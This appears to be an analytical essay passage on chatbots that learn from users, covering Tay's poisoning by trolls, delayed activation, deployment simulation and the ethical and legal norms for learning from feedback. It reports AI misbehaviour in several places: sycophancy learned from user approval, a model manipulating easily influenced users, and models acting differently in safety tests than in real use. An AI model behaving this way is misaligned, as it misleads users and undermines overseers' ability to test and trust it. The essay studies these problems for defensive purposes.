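The figures also cover only one bad lesson, which lasts 30 days and spoils 3,000 replies in total. If a new one like it gets through every day, 30 are active at once after a month, and together they spoil 3,000 replies a day.

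An output filter could also help the developer discover the lesson, since it would block 90 more replies a day. But if the filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless replies, it already blocks about 10,000 a day, and that number would vary by about 100 by chance, so the developer would probably not notice the extra 90 in the total. Counting blocked replies by subject would give the developer a much better chance, because 90 extra blocks about food safety would stand out.

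### Can a system learn without speaking?

Developers can let a chatbot learn from users without having it learn in public. Miller and colleagues contrast Tay with Candid, an anonymous social network whose software learned from what people posted but wrote nothing itself. The software scored each post and blocked those beyond a cut-off. Trolls could perhaps have influenced these scores, but they could not have made the software write a slur.

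Candid avoided Tay's failure, but only with heavy moderation. *This App Founder Says Anonymous Comments Allow People to Be More Honest* (Ingram, 2016) reports that Candid removed more than 40% of posts, and at times as much as 70%, for spam, trolling and other abuse. Ten people in India worked around the clock reviewing posts for removal, though the network had only about 100,000 messages. Reddy said that only the worst hate speech and threats came down, which is hard to reconcile with a removal rate above 40% unless much of the removed material was spam. There are no published figures on how many harmless posts Candid removed.

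Miller and colleagues recognise that people may see this as a threat to free speech. They suggest telling people why a post seemed offensive and letting them appeal, which would also help the developers correct the software. They argue that any remaining harm affects a single person instead of a large public. This is too optimistic, because a decision to remove a post is also an output, even though it contains no words. If the software learned to treat a dialect as abusive, it would silence everyone who speaks it at once, and other users would not know what they were missing.

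They also say that Candid had much the same goal as Tay, since both were meant to learn to understand conversation. But Tay had to write pleasant posts rather than just recognise unpleasant ones, as Candid did. A closer equivalent for a chatbot would be to let one copy learn from users' conversations while another, with frozen weights, replies to users. Nobody outside the company would see what the learning copy wrote. But the learning copy is only useful if what it learns eventually reaches users.

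Developers could also have people check replies before they appear. Miller and colleagues claim that human monitoring would have kept all of Tay's offensive tweets from the public. This would be true only if the monitors had approved every tweet in advance and recognised every bad one. Miller and colleagues also point out that trolls who never see their slur appear can't tell whether their attack worked, and may lose interest without an audience. But checking every reply in advance would delay replies and reduce users' privacy. It also wouldn't stop a system like Tay from learning the slur, unless the developer used the reviewers' rejections to correct the system.

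### Learning now and using it later

Leibo and colleagues propose delayed activation as a remedy for what they call "the Tay problem". Their system would learn what a community finds acceptable from its members' approval and disapproval. Before revising a norm, it would assess whether the person giving this feedback was trustworthy. The new norm would then stay inactive until it had passed safety checks, including simulated attacks by coordinated groups. A delay of a few weeks does little damage if the community's norms really have changed, and the tests may reveal when trolls have only made it look that way.

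OpenAI already uses a test that suits this purpose, which it calls deployment simulation. It takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply, has an unreleased model write a new one, and searches the new replies for failures. After the release, it can check the forecast against how often the same failures occur in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that these forecasts were much more accurate than ordinary tests for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In tests with GPT-5 models, the method was right 92% of the time about whether a problem would increase or decrease, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

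The lesson in the invented example would be common enough to find this way. It spoils one reply in 10,000, and the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, according to *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). If the developer replayed $n$ conversations, the chance of producing at least one spoiled reply would be

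$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

which is about 95% when $n$ is 30,000. The developer would then still have to recognise the reply as bad. A rarer fault could escape the test and nonetheless affect many people. On a service that sends 100 million replies a day, a fault in one reply per million produces 100 bad replies daily.

Tests built from artificial tasks can mislead in other ways. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in real use when they met a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose shifted the results substantially, and telling it a false purpose shifted them in the opposite direction. A developer who relied on such tests might hold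 back a harmless lesson because the model misunderstood the task. A model that guessed the purpose correctly could also look safer than it was.

Tests on real conversations reduce this problem, but outsiders can rarely check them. OpenAI acknowledges that companies usually cannot share these conversations with independent researchers because they are private. Delayed activation may therefore let a company decide whether to release a lesson when it benefits from the release and outsiders can rarely examine the evidence.

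Delay also slows some kinds of learning far more than others. Cursor Tab's training method needs users' reactions to the current version, because reactions to an earlier one don't accurately show how to improve it. If Cursor held back each update for a week of tests, users would spend that week reacting to the old version. Cursor could then make only about one update a week instead of 84, assuming a two-hour cycle now. For a model that a company retrains from stored conversations every few months, an extra week would hardly matter.

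Urgent corrections are harder to handle. If a manufacturer recalls a medicine today, a chatbot that must wait two weeks before using the news will keep recommending the medicine until then. The developer could exempt urgent lessons from the wait, but trolls would then present their lies as urgent. It could instead accept urgent changes only from a few trusted sources, such as a medicines regulator. This works for recalls but doesn't help when a user is the first to notice a danger.

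### What only real use reveals

Some harms do not appear in any test on past conversations. When a developer replays a conversation with a new model, the user's messages are still responses to the old one, so the replay can't show what the user would have said to the new model, whether they would have followed its advice, or whether they would have come to depend on it after three months. If people begin using a chatbot for something new, there are no old conversations about it to replay. Lee's argument is strongest here, because a developer can discover such harms only by letting people use the system.

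A trial with volunteers limits how many people take the risk, but a small trial will usually miss a rare harm. Suppose a new version seriously harms one user in 100,000. In a trial with 1,000 people, the chance that it harms even one of them is about 1%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the developer would need about 300,000 people, which is effectively a release, and should expect to harm three of them.

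The choice of volunteers is also a problem. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the model learned to behave badly only towards the small minority of users who were easy to influence. If a trial excluded vulnerable people to protect them, testers would miss this behaviour and those people would be exposed to it after release. Including them would mean deliberately exposing the people most likely to be harmed.

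Releasing a version to a small share of users first reduces the harm done after a problem is discovered, but not the number of bad replies it takes to discover it. Suppose that users report one in ten of the bad replies caused by the earlier lesson, which spoils one reply in 10,000, and that the developer needs 20 reports to notice a pattern. The developer then notices after 200 bad replies, which takes two days with a full release and 200 days if only 1% of users have the new version. Between the discovery and the repair, each day of delay produces 100 bad replies with the full release and one with the smaller release. To reduce the harm before the discovery, the developer has to get more of the bad replies reported. If volunteers knew what to look for and reported half of them, 40 bad replies would be enough. That is feasible for wrong medical advice if the volunteers include doctors, but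 much harder for flattery, because few people report a chatbot for agreeing with them.

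## What norms have been proposed for learning from users?

Developers can discover some of a chatbot's faults only by releasing it, so they need standards for doing so responsibly. Ethicists, designers and lawmakers have proposed standards for who may teach a system, whose norms it should follow, and how it may change once people rely on it. A release that meets one of these standards can violate another.

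### An added burden of care

Miller and colleagues argued after Tay that developers of learning software owe the public more care than other developers do. They define learning software as any program that changes itself in response to its interactions. In 2008 they had written that everyone who designs, buys, trains or deploys such a program shares the duty to prevent harm, and that failing to know how it will behave is "itself an ethical lapse".

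Their rule that ignorance is no excuse is more reasonable if it means that a developer who expects surprises has to prepare for them and can't use surprise as a defence afterwards. Taken literally, the rule would condemn every release of a learning system, since nobody can know everything such a system will do.

Miller and colleagues borrow from two philosophers. One of them, Ibo van de Poel, calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience with it to judge its benefits and risks. He says such experiments should avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and be just. Miller and colleagues say that Microsoft followed some of these principles with Tay and not others, but they don't work through the case. Autonomy and justice are the easiest to apply. Unlike the people who tweeted at Tay, the people it insulted did not choose to take part, and they gained nothing from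 the experiment.

Luciano Floridi, who studies outcomes that many people and programs produce together, argues that most single actions are morally neutral but many lean slightly towards good or evil. A society therefore needs "moral aggregators", which combine the actions that lean towards good, and "moral fragmenters", which isolate and neutralise the others. Miller and colleagues apply this idea to trolls, but it fits ordinary approval even better. Training on a million thumbs up for flattering replies can make a chatbot sycophantic, even though each one is harmless by itself. Limiting how much ratings count in training would work as a fragmenter.

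From these ideas Miller and colleagues derive four imperatives:

- **Control the first learning environment.** The developer should start with volunteers who have opted in, regulate what they can say to the system, and record how it responds to each change.
- **Protect the public by law.** Learning software that deals with the public should have to pass something like the institutional review boards that vet university research on people.
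- **Be open about what nobody knows.** A review board needs all the details of a system, especially the gaps in the developer's understanding. After a limited release, the developer should tell users and the public about the system's weaknesses as well as its advantages.
- **Add safeguards and tests.** Learning software needs more testing, more filtering and more safety features than other software, and more time before anyone outside the company feels its effects.

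They support the call for outside review with a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, which failed to distinguish a white lorry from the sky. They acknowledge that Autopilot was not learning software, but the case shows the limits of consent. The driver who died had chosen to use an experimental system, but the lorry driver had not. Volunteers who test a chatbot likewise can't consent for bystanders.

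The imperatives are sensible, but they don't specify how much testing is enough, so a developer can't tell when it has met them. Review boards also approve studies with a beginning and an end, and no board could examine every version of a coding model that changes several times a day. A board could instead approve the update procedure (the data, the tests and the limits on each update) and examine it again only when it changes.

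Learning software is also hard to define. OpenAI trains on users' ratings, but the weights of its released models stay fixed until the next version, so it is debatable whether ChatGPT counts. More testing also does little to prevent sycophancy if the tests measure users' approval, as with the GPT-4o update.

### Learning from everyone, applying it locally

Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, would let far more people teach a system. They call behaviour appropriate when it fits what a community encourages and discourages in a particular context. People teach each other what is appropriate through "sanctions", which here include approval as well as disapproval, and Leibo and colleagues want AI systems to learn from the same signals.

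Some researchers doubt that humanity has a hidden set of shared values that AI could be made to follow. They argue that societies hold together by managing disagreement, through means such as courts, legislatures and manners. They therefore reject a single standard for all chatbots. A comedy-writing assistant can use language that a kindergarten teaching assistant can't, even if the same model runs both.

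They list five properties that would help people accept decisions about a system's behaviour as legitimate.

| Property | What it asks of developers |
|---|---|
| Decentralisation and specialisation | Let communities and app makers set standards for their own systems |
| Contextualisation | Give the system information about the setting and purpose of a conversation |
| Dynamism | Let the system keep learning as the culture changes |
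| Democratic learning | Learn from all users all the time, but apply a lesson elsewhere only if the contexts have something in common |
| Transparency | Disclose the norms that designers built in, and disclose when a system follows a particular group's culture |

Restricting where a lesson applies could help minorities. Leibo and colleagues mention that automatic filters often rate drag queens' posts as toxic because they contain insults, which the community uses playfully. A chatbot that belonged to this community could learn the playful meaning without anyone else's chatbot learning to insult people. Speakers of a minority dialect could also teach their own chatbot without the majority's usage overriding theirs.

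Leibo and colleagues give no test for when two contexts have enough in common, so somebody still has to decide. A students' cooking forum and a hospital kitchen share a subject, but a mistake in the hospital could kill someone. Leibo and colleagues also suggest that the shared base model might keep learning from all the local models without seeing private data. That would protect privacy, but it could spread a local lesson to every other community.

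Learning the context can itself intrude on privacy. People judge what is appropriate partly by a speaker's age, gender or race, and a system that knows these things can learn to discriminate. A system can sometimes rely on the user's choice of app instead, since someone who opens a comedy-writing assistant has indicated what sort of language to expect.

Leibo and colleagues propose checking whether a user is a trustworthy teacher, to stop attacks like the one on Tay. This check can conflict with learning from everyone. A group member who objects to a word the others use may be a troll, or may be the first to notice that the word hurts people. If the system trusts users because they agree with existing norms, it will learn about a change in norms only after most people have adopted it.

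Feedback also takes effort, and every member benefits from a well-taught chatbot whether or not they helped teach it. Many will leave the work to others, and those who do it may not be typical. Leibo and colleagues would therefore infer approval from ordinary messages as well as from feedback buttons. But this brings back the problem that Kongsilp found in the simulated shop, where the model learned from polite thanks it received even when it had failed.

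### When a community teaches hatred

Leibo and colleagues acknowledge a danger of local control, which is that an extremist social network could tell its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. Checking for trustworthy teachers would make this worse. A member who teaches the chatbot hatred is reporting the network's norms accurately, so the check would favour that member over a dissenter.

In response, Leibo and colleagues would make the base model's provider responsible for fundamental safety, ethical and legal safeguards, and each community responsible for the rest. This leaves open which safeguards are fundamental. They ask whether a provider should stop a community from customising a chatbot in this way, or whether the provider would be misusing its power by doing so. They think the answer depends on the circumstances and the law, and suggest that the people affected could help write the policy.

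They also expect competition to help, because a community that tolerates harmful discrimination will probably attract few new users. This is a weak safeguard against extremists, since hatred may attract the people they want to recruit. The targets of that hatred never joined the network, so they can't protect themselves by leaving it.

Under the principles of Miller and colleagues, a provider that lets strangers teach its model shares responsibility with the community for the result, because it knew that it could not foresee some of what they would teach. The principles don't specify what the provider should prevent the model from learning.

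In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) offers a way to choose norms. He argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, without having to prove which morality is true. A ban on inciting violence would probably pass this test more easily than a ban on swearing. Leibo and colleagues distrust the search for a common moral core because one group may end up imposing its values on others. But their fundamental safeguards apply to every community, so the safeguards need a justification that people in different communities could accept.

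### Does approval make a lesson right?

A community can consider terrible things appropriate, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledge with the example of slavery. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) explain why this matters for any system that learns its values by observing people. They consider the argument that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest. Even if the premise is true, the conclusion does not follow, because the premise contains nothing about right or wrong. Philosophers call this mistake, inferring what ought to be from what is, the naturalistic fallacy.

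A developer could make the argument valid by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect the preferences and values people show. But that premise is unacceptable, since people cheat and whole societies have condoned racism. The developer could also keep bad behaviour out of the training data, but then the system's norms would come from the developer's principles and no longer simply from what people do.

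Kim and colleagues give the example of a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. On a crowded New York street, it might have learned to jostle people and become a "demon wheelchair". It behaved well because somebody had chosen suitable pedestrians for it to watch. Kim and colleagues consider such a choice reasonable as long as the developer states and justifies the principles behind it. The same applies to a filter that removes ratings because they contradict the majority, since it relies on the principle that the majority is usually right.

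They also call Tay purely imitative, which the public evidence does not establish, but their argument does not depend on it.

Their alternative uses ethical reasoning to set the conditions that an action must meet, and observation to check whether it meets them. For example, respect for autonomy might require a chatbot to get a user's agreement before remembering a secret. No survey of users could establish that principle, but whether a particular user has agreed is a question of fact.

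Learning what users approve of is still better than copying what they do. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, distinguish descriptive norms, which concern what people commonly do, from injunctive norms, which concern what they approve of. Cheating, for instance, is common, although most people condemn it. Their program keeps separate records of how often people do something and whether they consider it permissible. A chatbot needs the same distinction, because users who swear at it may not want it to swear back. But what people approve of is also just a fact about them, so the objection from Kim and colleagues applies here too.

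Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, tested whether fixed principles can protect a learner from bad teachers. For each possible verdict on an action, their program calculates a belief score, $\text{Bel}$, from the evidence that directly supports the verdict, and a plausibility score, $\text{Pl}$, which is 1 minus the evidence against it. It believes the verdict if

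$$\frac{\text{Bel} + \text{Pl}}{2} \geq 0.9$$

If the program relies only on testimony, it will accept any claim repeated often enough. The researchers therefore gave one version five fixed principles. Four forbid harming others, treating them unfairly, restricting their freedom and blocking their access to resources, and the fifth requires helping them. This version checks whether a principle settles the question before using testimony. If it can infer that kicking a dog is a kind of harm, it will not accept that kicking dogs is good, however many times people say so.

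They then reversed the normal judgements, teaching both versions that hitting people and eating with one's fingers are obligatory. A good learner should reject the first lesson but accept the second, because eating with one's fingers is only a matter of manners.

| Version | Moral cases judged correctly | Reversed conventions learned |
|---|---|---|
| Without fixed principles | 0 of 34 | 75 of 75 |
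| With fixed principles | 28 of 34 | 74 of 75 |

The principles protected the program in all 27 cases that involved a prohibition, but in only one of the seven that involved the duty to help. A ban on harm covers every way of harming someone, whereas a duty to help does not specify whom to help, when or how much. This gap is serious for a chatbot, because a user who tells it to stop warning people about food poisoning is teaching it to withhold help, and the principles might not block that lesson.

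The test also favoured the program, because it received each case in logical notation and the researchers added missing concepts by hand and relabelled disputed cases to fit their principles. Unlike the program, large language models don't check their conclusions against a list of axioms. The experiment does show that a system can keep some principles fixed while learning local manners, but it can't show that those principles are right.

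A developer could also derive norms from the purpose of a conversation. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) analyses what makes communication between people and chatbots succeed, and uses this to formulate ideal norms for different kinds of conversation. For example, a chatbot may invent facts when helping with a novel but not when answering a medical question. Users' ratings could help it learn to follow such norms well, but would not determine the norms.

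### How much may a product change?

A change to a product can harm users even when it breaks no moral principle. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), Amershi, Weld and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, proposed 18 guidelines for products that use AI. They recommend that a product learn from its users' behaviour but "update and adapt cautiously". It should also show users how their actions will affect its later behaviour, let them control what it monitors, and notify them when its abilities change.

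According to Microsoft's *Guideline 14*, caution involves considering the scale and speed of changes, studying how they might disrupt users, and avoiding new errors on tasks the system used to do well. A better average can hide such errors. Suppose the old version answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly and the new one answers 920. The new version may have corrected 70 of the old one's errors but got 50 questions wrong that the old one answered correctly, leaving people who relied on those 50 answers worse off.

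Caution in this sense means avoiding disruption, which is not the same as avoiding harm. A chatbot that flatters people slightly more each week doesn't disrupt anyone, so a sudden change of personality would be easier to catch under the guideline than gradual sycophancy.

Amershi and colleagues developed the guidelines by condensing 168 recommendations and asking 49 practitioners to look for examples in 20 products. The participants found 313 cases in which a product followed a guideline and 277 in which it violated one. This is good evidence that the guidelines are relevant to real products, but the study did not test whether following them makes a product safer. It also included no general-purpose chatbot. The closest products were voice assistants, which participants used only to set reminders. Some participants found it hard to judge in a single session whether a product updated cautiously.

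An earlier draft told developers to "be especially conservative in the beginning", much as Miller and colleagues do. The researchers dropped this advice because they found no examples of it in the 13 products they examined at that stage. They still thought it was important for the underlying model but hard to see in an interface.

The guidelines are compatible with delayed activation, since a developer can tell users what effect their feedback will have without applying it at once. However, Amershi and colleagues note that explaining a search engine's rankings would make them easier to manipulate. Similarly, if a developer discloses that a chatbot changes an answer after five similar complaints, trolls learn how many complaints they need. A developer could give such details to a review board in confidence and tell the public only that complaints may change the chatbot.

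### The European rule on feedback loops

The EU's AI Act has a rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. It appears in paragraph 4 of *Article 15*, as reproduced by the European Commission. Developers must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk of what the Act calls feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take measures against any that remain.

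Training a chatbot on users' approval of its flattery could create such a loop. Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to resist attacks by unauthorised outsiders who exploit their vulnerabilities, with measures against data poisoning where appropriate. It is less clear whether this covers a registered user who gives dishonest ratings, because that person is authorised to use the rating button.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions. They interpret robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions to a system's performance. This interpretation does not easily cover less obvious harms such as sycophancy, because a chatbot that becomes sycophantic may perform better on the measures its developer uses.

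Article 15 covers high-risk systems, a category that depends mainly on what a system is for. Learning from users, or having many of them, is not enough to put a chatbot in that category. According to The National Law Review, it includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A chatbot that a company uses to select job applicants may therefore be high-risk, while one that suggests recipes is not. Nolte and colleagues also examine Article 55, which sets separate requirements for some general-purpose models, possibly including those behind popular chatbots, but the rule on feedback loops is in Article 15.

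Even high-risk systems don't have to comply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems that are built into regulated products, or serve as their safety components, now have until 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

Miller and colleagues would regulate software because it learns from the public, whereas the EU regulates it because of what people use it for. The EU's approach spares harmless products, such as a music service that learns its listeners' tastes. But it also means the feedback-loop rule has no effect on general-purpose chatbots, even those trained on their users' approval.

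### One release, several verdicts

Suppose a company in the EU offers a chatbot to online forums. Each forum gets its own copy, and training updates that copy's weights every night based on members' reactions. One customer is a student cooking forum with 20,000 members. They write in crude slang, most believe that cooked rice keeps for two weeks, and they enjoy jokes about what foreign students eat. They all mean well, so a troll filter would exclude none of them.

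| Standard | Can all members teach it from the first day? | Crude slang | The claim about rice | Jokes about foreign students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | No, volunteers first | Test before release | Test before release | Isolate if harmful |
| Leibo and colleagues | Yes, after stress tests and with new norms delayed | Learn it for this forum | Left to the provider's safeguards | Depends on the provider's limits |
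| Kim and colleagues | No rule on timing | Allowed if no principle forbids it | Popularity does not justify the advice | Popularity does not justify them |
| Olson and Forbus's principles | Yes | Learn it | Block it only if the system knows that it causes harm | Block them if the system recognises harm or unfairness |
| Amershi and colleagues | Yes, with controls and notice of changes | Match the forum's norms | No direct rule | Two guidelines conflict |
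| EU, Article 15(4) | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The clearest disagreement is over the launch. Miller and colleagues would begin with a small group of volunteers, even if the other members had to wait. Leibo and colleagues would worry that a small group does not represent the forum. The company could reduce the conflict by choosing volunteers from different parts of the forum, including foreign students, but at first it would still be learning from only some of the members.

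Amershi and colleagues tell designers to match relevant social norms and avoid reinforcing unfair stereotypes. On this forum, jokes that stereotype foreign students are the norm, so the company can't fully follow both guidelines. Some participants in the Amershi study found these two guidelines hard to apply, and one asked who defines what is "undesirable and unfair". A vote among members would not settle that question, because the students being joked about are a minority.

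The claim about rice is more dangerous than the jokes, yet most of these standards offer less guidance on it because they concern conduct rather than facts. Even Olson and Forbus's ban on harm would fail if the program lacked the information that badly stored rice can make people ill. The company needs a separate rule that members' reactions can't change food safety advice, and it should check that advice against official guidance.

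If a university later used the same chatbot to grade catering students, Article 15(4) could apply from December 2027. The company would then have to look for feedback loops, although the chatbot would already have been learning from the forum every night for a year and giving the students advice about food throughout.
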